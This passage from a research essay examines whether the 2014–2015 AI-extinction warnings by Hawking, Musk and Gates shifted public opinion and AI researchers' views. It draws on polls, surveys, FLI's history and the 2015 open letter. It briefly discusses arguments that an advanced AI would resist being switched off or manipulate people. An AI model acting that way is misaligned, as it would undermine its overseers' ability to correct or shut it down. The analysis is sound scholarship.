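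Some scholars give the speakers a larger role. The English abstract of *Robots vs algorithms* (Crépel, 2022) describes a 2015 open letter signed by Musk, Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky as a milestone in reviving old stories about AI. Those names suggest that the letter was FLI's July letter on autonomous weapons, which came after the warnings, rather than its January letter on research. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) gives a chronology of how prestigious commentators with doubtful knowledge of AI shaped the view of it as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. A chronology can show who spoke and when, but not how much journalists would have written about the danger if the commentators had kept quiet.

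Research on the tone of coverage is also inconclusive. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites evidence that the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* grew more critical of AI, but also Garvey and Maskal's finding that most AI news from 1956 to 2018 was positive.

The search data have the same gap as the data on British and American articles. Crépel and Cardon mention in a footnote that Google searches for AI in the United States increased from 2015 to 2019, a period that leaves out 2014. None of these studies reports weekly or monthly figures around the five statements, so nobody can tell from them whether coverage or searches jumped on those dates, or how quickly any jump faded.

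### Polls after the warnings

In December 2014, the month of Hawking's BBC interview, YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed with him that AI could lead to the end of humanity. According to *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead*, 27% said it probably would and 50% said it probably would not. The share who said it probably would was 38% among people under 30 and 17% among those over 65.

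Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015 and asked how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28% somewhat worried, a total of 44%, with a margin of error of about three points. Nearly all the rest were "not too" or "not at all" worried. The 44% total and YouGov's much lower 27% don't necessarily conflict, because a person can be somewhat worried about something they think will probably not happen.

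Monmouth also asked how much people had heard about recent developments in AI. Only 12% had heard a lot, and 35% had heard nothing, four months after Hawking's interview and two months after Gates's answer. The three groups were about equally worried (44% of those who had heard a lot, 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing). If news about AI had been making people worry, those who had heard a lot should have been the most worried. College graduates had heard more about AI and were much less worried (28%, against 54% of people with a high-school education or less), so differences in education could hide a modest effect of the news, but probably not a large one.

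In 2016, many Britons agreed that AI threatened humanity when asked directly, but few named it among the likely causes of human extinction. Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) reported a YouGov survey for the British Science Association in which 36% thought the rise of AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. In the same survey, 60% expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). But when YouGov asked Britons that year to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 5% chose robots or AI, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023).

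Americans could also fear AI in the long run while expecting to benefit from it. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 Gallup survey in which 76% expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives. It also cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator*. Many people already knew the idea of machines turning on humanity long before Hawking's warning.

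### Comparisons with earlier polls

One of Monmouth's questions dates from 1987, when the firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do society more good than harm. Monmouth repeated it in 2015 and again in January 2023, when it polled 805 adults with a margin of error of 5.7 points (Monmouth University, 2023).

| Percentage of US adults | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would do more harm than good | 39 | 42 | 41 |
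| More good than harm | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| About equal amounts of each | 29 | 43 | 46 |
| Very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | no figure | 44 | 55 |

The share expecting more harm rose by only three points between 1987 and 2015, while the share expecting more good nearly halved. Other events in those 28 years could account for either change. The small rise in expected harm also does not prove that worry about human existence stayed level, because that worry rose by 11 points between 2015 and 2023 while the answers about harm barely changed.

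European surveys come closer to a before-and-after comparison. Interviewers for the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked the same questions about robots in March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017. Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, used the answers of some 26,800 people per survey in 27 countries. They combined the answers to three questions into a score from 0 to 9. The questions covered people's general view of robots, whether robots were good for society and whether they were needed for hard or dangerous jobs. The average score fell from 6.20 to 6.01 and then to 5.79. Robohub reported that 70% of Europeans had a positive view of robots in 2012 and 64% in late 2014.

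The decline averaged about 0.07 points a year before December 2014 and 0.10 a year afterwards, a small difference. The middle survey also took place after most of the warnings, so neither interval falls entirely before them. Interviewers had described a robot as a machine that helps people with everyday or dangerous tasks, which is very different from the systems Hawking feared.

Answers about particular tasks suggest that fear of losing jobs explains the decline better than fear of extinction does. Comfort with having a robot assist at work, on a scale from 0 to 9, hardly changed between 2012 and 2014 (5.09 to 5.00) but dropped to 4.17 by 2017. Comfort with robot surgery rose slightly over the same five years.

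Public concern about AI is now far greater than it was in 2016. In YouGov polling, still only 7% of Britons named AI as a likely cause of extinction in February 2022, but 17% did in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. More recently, ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reported King's College London research in which 41% of the public were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it positive for humanity. The timing of the increase suggests that experience of the technology, and the newer warnings that came with it, spread the fear of extinction far more than the 2014–2015 warnings did.

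### The monthly data that would settle the point

Researchers could still find out whether the warnings raised coverage by counting articles in many British and American newspapers, monthly or, better, weekly, from about 2010 to 2018. Archives exist for this work. Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, for instance, have analysed articles on AI and automation in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1985 to 2020. For each week, researchers would calculate the share of all published articles that mention AI together with extinction or loss of control. They could then use an interrupted time series to see whether the share jumped after each statement and how many weeks it took to fall back.

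A second count should leave out every article that names Hawking, Musk or Gates. If this count rose along with the full count, the subject had spread beyond the three men, and journalists had not just reported their remarks and moved on.

Two comparison series would help rule out other causes. The number of articles about machine learning or self-driving cars should rise with progress in AI, but much less after a warning about extinction. The number of articles about unrelated dangers, such as asteroids or pandemics, would show whether interest in stories about catastrophe had increased generally.

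The best dates to test are 24 October 2014, when Musk spoke, and 2 December 2014, when Hawking did. Both were answering questions, so neither timed his remark to follow an advance in AI. The spring article and Gates's answer are less useful, because the article was tied to the release of *Transcendence* and Gates's answer came in the same month as the open letter and Musk's donation.

It is too late to poll the public of early 2014, but Reddit posts from that time are dated. A program like the one Fast and Horvitz trained could sort them by week, including the weeks before Hawking's first article.

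## How the three men came to be worried

People in AI safety may have influenced Hawking, Musk and Gates before the three men issued their warnings. The evidence is strong for Hawking's first article, mixed for Musk and thin for Gates. Only a few of the relevant documents date from 2014 and early 2015. The rest are recollections, mostly from people with an interest in how the story is told.

### FLI and Hawking's first article

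*Life 3.0*, a book on the future of AI by Tegmark (2017), gives the fullest account of how FLI began. During a book tour in January 2014, Tegmark and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, discussed starting a non-profit to guide the use of powerful technologies. On 22 January they persuaded a friend, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, to join them. The following week Tegmark visited DeepMind in London, which Google had just bought, and came away feeling that its attempt to build general intelligence might succeed. The next evening he described the plan to Jaan Tallinn, one of the creators of Skype, who agreed within an hour to donate up to $100,000 a year. Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student, soon became the fifth founder.

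On 15 March about thirty students, professors and other thinkers met at the Tegmarks' house near Boston. They agreed that FLI's first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream, and Wilczek suggested starting with a newspaper article to make the subject harder to ignore. Tegmark asked Hawking, a fellow physicist, and Russell, whom he had never met, to write it with him and Wilczek. The *New York Times* and many other American newspapers turned the article down. Tegmark then posted it on his Huffington Post blog, and Arianna Huffington put it at the top of the site's front page.

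The first of the 2014–2015 warnings was almost certainly an FLI project. Tegmark has reason to overstate FLI's part, and Musk and Hawking both endorsed his book, according to its publisher, Penguin Random House. But his account fits the evidence from 2014, when Häggström guessed that Tegmark was behind the article, and the rejections don't flatter him.

This explains how Hawking came to sign the article, but not how he became worried. He was already on CSER's advisory board when the article appeared, so he was probably sympathetic before Tegmark asked. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), posted that May, names Tallinn as a founder of both CSER and FLI. Hawking also served on FLI's scientific advisory board until his death in 2018, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*.

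In Hawking's BBC interview in December, the interviewer raised the subject, and there is no sign that FLI or CSER had arranged the question. By then, though, Hawking had already put his name to the argument once and was advising people whose job was to make it.

### The network behind FLI

FLI's founders came out of an older community. Four of the five had attended workshops on reasoning run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit with close ties to MIRI (CFAR 2017). Tallinn and the Tegmarks went in March 2013, and that autumn they got to know a group in Boston who practised the same techniques and worried about human extinction. Krakovna lived in the group's shared house, where she first met Tallinn and Max Tegmark. Members of the group later did much of FLI's volunteer work.

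Krakovna guessed that without this community FLI probably would not have taken the form it did, and that the January 2015 conference might not have happened. She also thought that some of the founders would most likely have started a similar project. CFAR published her guess in a report on its own impact, so it deserves somewhat less weight. The dates are more useful, because they show that the people who organised Hawking's article had begun to come together a year before it appeared, as the common-cause account predicts.

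### Musk and DeepMind

Musk's concern predates his public statements and seems to have come from someone who was building AI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and co-founder of MIRI, introduced Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010. Thiel's firm became the first major investor in DeepMind. About two years later, Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's fund, which had also invested in SpaceX, and arranged to visit the SpaceX factory.

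Over lunch there, Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars in case of a disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would fail if superintelligent machines followed people to Mars and destroyed them there. Musk had not thought of that, and Isaacson (2023) writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, that Musk sat in silence for almost a minute. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

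The two versions agree on the essentials, but both probably come from the same two men, who were running rival AI efforts by 2023. If the story is right, Musk's worry came at least partly from both of the earlier causes in the common-cause account, because Hassabis was a developer who thought his own project could succeed, and he and his co-founders had links to Yudkowsky.

Musk acted on the worry in private long before he tweeted about it. Isaacson reports that within weeks Musk told Larry Page, Google's co-founder, about DeepMind, and that he raised the dangers of AI with Page "almost obsessively". When Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he and a friend, Luke Nosek, tried to raise the money to prevent it. Musk also spent an hour on a Skype call with Hassabis, arguing that Page should not control the future of AI. All this happened before FLI existed and before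 Bostrom's book came out. It shows that Musk was worried early on about who would own AI as well as about AI itself.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, dated the worry much earlier. In April 2026 he told the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Musk had worried about computers becoming smarter than people "since he was a young man in college", according to *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a ‘Terminator Outcome’*. That is hard to reconcile with Musk's surprise at Hassabis's remark, although a student could have wondered about intelligent machines without thinking of them as a threat to a Mars colony. The claim also suited Musk's case, in which he presented himself as the founder who cared about safety. Under questioning, he acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is run for profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

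Musk also testified that OpenAI essentially came out of a discussion in which Page called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Isaacson places this quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, which would make it a possible source of the 2014 warnings. But Tegmark, who was there, dates it to 18 July 2015, and Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, also put it in July 2015. The later date is better supported, so the quarrel came too late to explain anything Musk said in 2014, though it may help to explain OpenAI.

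### Bostrom's book and the FLI board

*Superintelligence* could not have started Musk's worry either, since he had bought his stake in DeepMind about two years before he recommended the book. But his August tweet, reproduced in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), begins with the book and then turns to the danger. So an advocate's work probably prompted this warning, as an advocate's request had prompted Hawking's article, though nobody is known to have asked Musk to tweet.

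Tegmark writes that Musk "appeared on our radar" through the tweet. Tegmark got in touch, and they spoke by phone a few weeks later. Musk agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board, to attend its planned conference, and possibly to fund a research programme. Here a public warning led to the recruitment, which is the order required if the warnings changed behaviour. The following January, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) also listed Musk and Hawking among CSER's advisers.

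By the time Musk spoke at MIT in October, he had agreed to advise FLI, an organisation of AI-risk advocates. Tegmark's reaction to the coverage suggests that they had not asked Musk to use the phrase "summoning the demon". He complained that the talk had been almost entirely about space, but most of the media reported only that phrase, usually out of context. FLI wanted AI researchers to find common ground, and Tegmark thought such coverage set them against one another. He and his colleagues decided to keep journalists out of their conference.

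Musk also heard from people who thought he was wrong. On 19 November 2014, Mark Zuckerberg invited him to dinner with two of Facebook's leading AI researchers and two other executives, who tried to talk him out of his fears. According to Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and attended the dinner, Musk answered that he genuinely believed AI was dangerous. Metz first reported the dinner in 2018, so Musk was not saying this for the benefit of the press. A few weeks after the dinner, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

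The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held the Puerto Rico conference on 2–5 January 2015, the dates given in its *Our history*, and Musk attended after he had already issued his best-known warnings. CFAR also names FLI as the organiser. *The Letter That Stopped Silicon Valley* (2025) makes a common mistake by placing the meeting in January 2014 and crediting it to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, with Musk attending. That would put him at an advocates' meeting seven months before his tweet, which makes the advocates look much more responsible for his concern than they were.

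### Gates

Gates spoke last of the three, so he had the most opportunity to pick up the idea from others. He mentioned Musk in his Reddit answer in January 2015 and later recommended *Superintelligence*. Tegmark reported at the time that, in a public conversation with Musk that spring, Gates said he shared Musk's concerns and asked of people who dismissed them, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

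These references show whom Gates agreed with, but not necessarily who persuaded him, since people often cite a well-known figure for a view they already hold. He could have become worried through Musk, Bostrom's book, or colleagues at Microsoft, where Horvitz had been working on the subject since at least 2009. If Musk persuaded him, Gates's warning was an effect of the earlier ones, but on a speaker rather than a researcher. A letter or interview from before the summer of 2014 could help distinguish these possibilities.

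There is little sign that advocates recruited Gates. Tegmark wrote that FLI was "honored" by Gates's praise for its research programme, which sounds more like thanks to an outsider than to an ally.

### Whether recruitment makes the warnings unimportant

If advocates recruited the speakers, the warnings came partly from the field that the warnings are said to have created. After their work on Hawking's article, FLI's founders spent the rest of 2014 organising a conference and, with Russell's help, collecting ideas for research. Because the same people were working on both the warnings and the research, research could have grown after the warnings even if nobody had listened to them.

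It also makes an interrupted time series harder to interpret. If advocates arrange a statement to launch a campaign, any later rise will include the effects of the rest of the campaign.

This argument applies fully only to the spring article. Bostrom's book prompted Musk's tweet, but no one has reported that anyone asked him to write it. The other three statements were answers to questions. Musk had also been worried since about 2012, so FLI could hardly have given him the idea.

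A public figure recruited by advocates may still have had an effect that nobody else could have had. FLI's founders evidently believed something similar about Hawking, since they went looking for him even though they already had Wilczek, a Nobel laureate. Tegmark writes that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a few others had spent about a decade on the problem with little effect on mainstream AI researchers, some of whom were privately concerned but afraid of looking like alarmists. If researchers began to listen once Hawking had signed, his name may have helped in a way that the earlier arguments had not.

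Hawking's contribution is hard to isolate because Russell signed the article as well, and deep learning had made the subject look less remote. One would have to compare the article with a version signed only by Tegmark, Wilczek and Russell. That version would probably have reached fewer readers, though the article did not get into the *New York Times* even with Hawking's name on it. The version without Hawking might have done just as well with AI researchers, the audience FLI most wanted. Tegmark credits Russell, not Hawking, with making it possible to bring leading AI researchers on to the conference's organising committee. The article may have helped most by giving Tegmark a reason to contact Russell, which he did before anyone had read it.

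If Musk had been just as worried but had never said so in public, Tegmark might not have known to call him. But both men knew Hassabis, who had visited Tegmark at MIT in about 2012 and later joined the conference's organising committee, so an introduction would have been easy once somebody thought of it. Musk's tweet more likely sped up his meeting with FLI than made it possible. A delay could still have mattered, because the conference was only five months away when he posted the tweet.

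## What AI researchers said and signed

Two days before Gates answered on Reddit, two leaders of AI research publicly replied to the earlier warnings. Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was a former president. *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) begins by mentioning "several luminaries" who had spoken over the past year about a threat to humanity's future. The opening does not name them, but the description fits Hawking and Musk.

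The response by AI researchers most clearly tied to the warnings was only an article, and much of it was an argument that the real risks lay elsewhere.

### The risks Dietterich and Horvitz accepted

In January they listed programming errors, cyberattacks and badly specified instructions as the important risks, and wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction than to fact. That October they published a longer version in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, urged their colleagues to concentrate on five kinds of risk:

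- bugs in AI software, including bad behaviour in situations the designers did not foresee
- cyberattacks, for example by someone who tampers with the data a system learns from
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a system follows an instruction too literally, like a self-driving car that takes "as quickly as possible" to mean 125 mph
- shared control, where a person suddenly has to take over from a machine without a clear picture of the situation
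- effects on jobs and on the distribution of wealth

The Sorcerer's Apprentice problem is essentially Muehlhauser's paperclip example on a smaller scale, and Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that many stories about runaway superintelligence are variations on it. They doubted Hawking's prediction that machines would redesign themselves ever faster, because it conflicted with the limits that computational complexity places on how efficiently any program can learn and reason. If a problem is hard enough, even a cleverer machine needs an impractical amount of computing to solve it. But they conceded that nobody had studied the possibility in depth, and that machines designing their successors might still make large jumps in ability. They also pointed out that a system controlling weapons or a large part of the financial markets could be dangerous without being very intelligent.

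By October they had dropped the line about science fiction and wrote that computer scientists must investigate any way people could lose control of AI, even if they judged the risk to be very small and far in the future. They did not explain the change of tone, and conversations with colleagues could have caused it as easily as anything Hawking or Musk said.

Dietterich also gave the publicity some credit. In March 2015 he told Oregon State University, his employer, that a few small academic circles had long discussed the risks of AI, and that these risks were now getting "long-overdue attention". He called that attention, and the funding to support it, a very important step. He welcomed Musk's $10 million, although he wanted some of the first work to deal with cyberattacks.

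He seems to have been sceptical of the extreme scenarios both before and after the warnings. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* reproduces a comment he left on a survey of AI experts before Hawking and Musk raised the problem. He wrote that the chief danger from highly capable machines might be that they would manipulate people into acting for them, but he doubted that this would happen.

### The panel of 2008–2009 and the One Hundred Year Study

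Many of the same people had given much the same answer six years earlier. In 2008 Horvitz, then AAAI president, set up a panel of leading AI researchers to consider the field's long-term future, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Dietterich, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni among the panel's members. Ng and Etzioni later became two of the best-known critics of the warnings.

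In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that the panel was sceptical overall about runaway self-improvement and a large-scale loss of control. Its members nevertheless agreed that researchers should do more to understand and verify how complex systems behave. Some panelists felt that people outside the field were already treating the matter as urgent, partly because of Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name. The panel also wanted to explain to the public why scientists were not more worried.

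Researchers therefore needed no new ideas for their 2015 reply. In both cases, alarm outside the field led senior researchers to discount the worst outcomes while recommending research that would also reduce more ordinary risks. The 2014–2015 warnings gave this position a much larger audience.

The panel also led to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Horvitz concluded that a single meeting could not deal with all these questions, so he proposed a century-long programme in which a new group of experts would report every five years. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, writes that he took the proposal to Stanford University in early 2014 and that Stanford accepted it in June. Hawking's first article came out in April and May, so Stanford could have known about it when it agreed, but Musk's tweet and all the later warnings came afterwards.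 The study is good evidence for the common-cause account, because senior researchers were organising work on AI's effects for reasons that went back to 2009.

Loss of control was only one of the study's 18 suggested topics, which also included privacy, law, warfare and the slow adoption of AI in hospitals. Horvitz thought researchers should address people's anxieties even if they were unwarranted, and he also asked whether such anxiety might slow or stop valuable research. The first report, in 2016, dismissed superhuman robots as not on the horizon and probably not even possible. In *Human Compatible*, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Russell was surprised that AI researchers themselves would now call such AI impossible.

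### Three days in Puerto Rico

FLI's January conference in San Juan brought together the critics and the people who were worried. FLI kept journalists out and forbade participants to repeat what another person had said without permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an eleven-member organising committee that included Russell, Horvitz, Selman, Google's research director Peter Norvig and all three founders of DeepMind. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided the money and organisational support.

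After a morning of overview talks, the participants held long sessions on four subjects: the economy, how and when people might create human-level AI, whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, and law and ethics. Only the intelligence explosion session was mainly about what Hawking and Musk had warned of. Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn and Selman spoke in it.

In his talk, Selman explained why researchers' opinions had changed. He recalled in his slides (*Intelligence Explosion*) that the panel of 2008–2009 had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he thought, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. He mentioned "a series of events", but his main reason was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades developing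 methods for planning and reasoning, assuming that something else would supply perception. Now that deep learning could supply it, they could combine those methods in working robots and cars.

Selman had chaired the earlier panel, so he was well placed to judge. He gave this explanation at the height of the publicity, in the same session as Musk, and did not list the warnings among his reasons. Slides leave out much of what a speaker says, and Selman had not polled the people whose opinions he was describing, but he clearly favoured progress in AI as the cause. He had already expressed some concern himself in the survey that Dietterich also answered, where he called recent successes such as self-driving cars "both exciting and somewhat concerning".

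Others closer to the campaign agreed with him. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran CSER, which had Hawking and Musk among its advisers, so he had good reason to credit them. But in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he attributed the timing of the conference and the letter that followed it to rapid progress, which had made effects on society that once seemed far away "suddenly seem pressing". He mentioned Hawking only later, to cite his view of how important human-level AI would be.

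### The open letter

FLI published its open letter on 11 January. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then, according to CSER. In the short, mild letter, the signatories noted that AI was making steady progress and could bring enormous benefits, and recommended more research on making it "robust and beneficial". They summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They did not mention extinction or superintelligence. An attached list of research priorities included work in economics, law and computer security as well as AI.

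Researchers only had to believe that such work was important and timely, and that there were useful projects to start on, to agree with the letter. Someone who thought superintelligence impossible but worried about software errors in self-driving cars could consistently sign it. Dietterich and Horvitz were the second and third signatories. Yann LeCun also signed, although he had attended the November dinner at which Facebook's researchers tried to talk Musk out of his fears. So did Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and later used a survey to argue against Bostrom.

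*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the version of the letter in AAAI's magazine, lists the earliest signatories in the order they signed. Russell, the AAAI leaders, the founders of DeepMind and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio all come before Musk and Hawking. Seeing those two famous names on the list was therefore probably not why these researchers signed, although some of them had just spent a weekend with Musk. The signatories also cited the 2008–2009 panel, not the recent warnings, as an earlier result of the same concerns.

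The total number of signatures is weak evidence of AI researchers' views, because anyone could sign the letter. It had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time the magazine went to press, and the Future of Life Institute later counted more than 8,000. The signers included artists, filmmakers and journalists, among them the reporter who covered the letter for Gizmodo.

That report, like others, presented the letter as a warning. Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI who had signed the letter, also linked it to the warnings. His article *What risks does artificial intelligence pose?* (Walsh, 2015) introduced the letter and then turned directly to Hawking's remark about the end of the human race, which Walsh found ironic because Hawking had just welcomed smarter software for his speech system. FLI's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), links to coverage by 13 outlets, including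 the BBC and CNBC. The warnings and the famous signatories very likely helped attract that coverage, since a call for research on verifying software would not normally make the news.

The early signatures still matter because they showed that leading researchers would publicly support this kind of work. A funder such as Open Philanthropy could take them as a sign that the field would welcome its money. Russell had noticed a similar reluctance to speak in public. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quoted him in May 2015 as saying that senior people who had never publicly shown any concern privately thought the field needed to take the issue very seriously. If he was right, the events of that winter may have made an existing opinion easier to express without changing many minds. The warnings could have contributed to that, but so could a mild letter with Russell's and Dietterich's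 names at the top.

### The researchers who objected

The warnings also provoked opposition. By spring 2015 several journalists had contrasted the fears of Gates, Musk and Hawking with the calm of people who built AI, usually Ng or LeCun. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, complained that these articles kept quoting the same few sceptics, and published a list of eminent researchers who took the danger seriously. His list was selective too, because it included only people who had made strong statements. But several of those statements were years old, so the warnings could not have prompted them.

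Ng and LeCun defended their position that December at a symposium on the effects of machine learning on society, held during NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Conn (2015) reported the debate for FLI in *The AI Wars*. Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travelling to the star system Alpha Centauri. Both thought progress might stall for years or decades, as it had before.

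LeCun also argued that AI would lack the drives that make people harm one another, and he could think of no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. This does not really answer the argument Muehlhauser took from Russell, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody builds in the instinct. LeCun would have had to show that future systems would not plan that way, or that engineers could easily stop them.

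Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the symposium that AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized", and that it was responsible to start preparing before such a large change. Ng was glad that people were studying the ethics of AI but did not want to spend his own time on it, and he considered unemployment the biggest challenge. Judging by this debate, Ng had heard the warnings and had an answer to them, but they had not changed what he worked on, which is what the attention-only account predicts.

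Etzioni tried to settle the matter with data. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, a title it gives for long and significant contributions to AI. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the results from 80 replies, a response rate of 41%:

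| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Fellows | Percentage of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0 | 0 |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 6 | 7.5 |
| Over 25 years away | 54 | 67.5 |
| It will not arrive at all | 20 | 25 |

Etzioni concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that Etzioni had not asked about a threat in his survey. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and objected to being counted among the unworried. He and Dafoe added that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of experts believed superintelligence was inevitable.

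Dafoe and Russell were right about what the survey could show, because a person can expect a danger in forty years and still want to prepare for it, as Muehlhauser and Bostrom did. But the result does count against anyone who took the warnings to mean that superintelligence was close. Twenty of the 80 Fellows thought it would never come. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should assess the risk using data, and said that he and his critics still disagreed on many details.

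### What the surveys measured

Several groups have surveyed researchers' views on the danger of AI, which were already divided decades before the 2014–2015 warnings. In the early 1970s, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk "negligible" and most of the others called it "substantial".

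Müller and Bostrom carried out the last large survey before the warnings and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Between late 2012 and spring 2013 they wrote to 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave an average of 24% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The 8% figure that Muehlhauser cited came from the group of 100 most-cited AI authors, only 29 of whom replied. Müller and Bostrom did not ask whether safety research deserved more effort.

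Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, and her colleagues did ask that question, but not until May and June 2016. They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people (21%) responded (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). Some of the team had a stake in the subject. Grace had signed the open letter as a MIRI researcher, and FLI and Open Philanthropy supported the survey. The team tried to avoid attracting only researchers who were worried about AI by leaving the topic out of the invitation.

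AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and other researchers ran a similar one in 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the results.

| Survey | Want society to give AI safety research more priority | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, most-cited authors | not asked | 8% (mean) |
| 2016 | 49% | 5% (median) |
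| 2019 | no figure | 2% (median) |
| 2022 | 68% | 5% (median), 14% (mean) |
| 2023 | 70% | 5% (median), 9% (mean) |

No question in this series of surveys went to the same kind of researcher both before and after the warnings. The 2012–13 figure is a mean and the 2016 figure a median, so comparing them can't show whether researchers had become less worried. A few very worried people can raise a mean considerably without moving the median, as the 2022 and 2023 results show. The later surveys also used a more demanding definition of advanced AI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and went to machine-learning authors of all kinds rather than the most cited. Müller and Bostrom had hoped that someone would repeat their exact questionnaire. Repeating it in 2015 with the same groups would have given at least a rough measure of the change.

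Support for safety research probably did grow between 2016 and 2022. Only 167 people answered that question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but samples of that size would rarely differ by more than nine or ten points by chance, and these differ by 19. The growth came too late to be a simple response to Hawking or Musk, and AI advanced a great deal in those six years. The median chance researchers gave to catastrophe was 5% in both years, so support for safety research can evidently grow without more belief in the danger that Hawking described. This also fits the pattern of signatures on the open letter.

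ChatGPT and two widely publicised letters on AI risk came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, yet the share of respondents wanting more safety research rose by only two points. That suggests publicity has little effect on researchers' answers to this question, but respondents were comparing the priority they wanted with the priority safety had at the time. If society was already doing more by 2023, someone who answered "more" in both years could have become much keener on safety research without changing their answer.

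In the 2016 survey, more than a year after the open letter, Grace and colleagues showed respondents Russell's argument that a highly capable system with the wrong objective would be dangerous. Seventy per cent considered this at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems in the field. AI Impacts described "broad support" for the arguments about AI safety in its summary and gave the second figure little attention. The 63% is more relevant to whether the warnings changed research, because it is about how researchers would use their own time.

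### Whether opinion "changed quickly", and why

In her report on the NIPS debate, Conn wrote that many AI researchers still weren't worried about safety, but that most acknowledged it was better to consider it sooner rather than later. This fits the evidence better than her opening claim that few were worried at the start of 2015, "but that all changed quickly". Even Ng approved of others working on safety, and in the 2016 survey only about one researcher in nine wanted society to give that work less priority.

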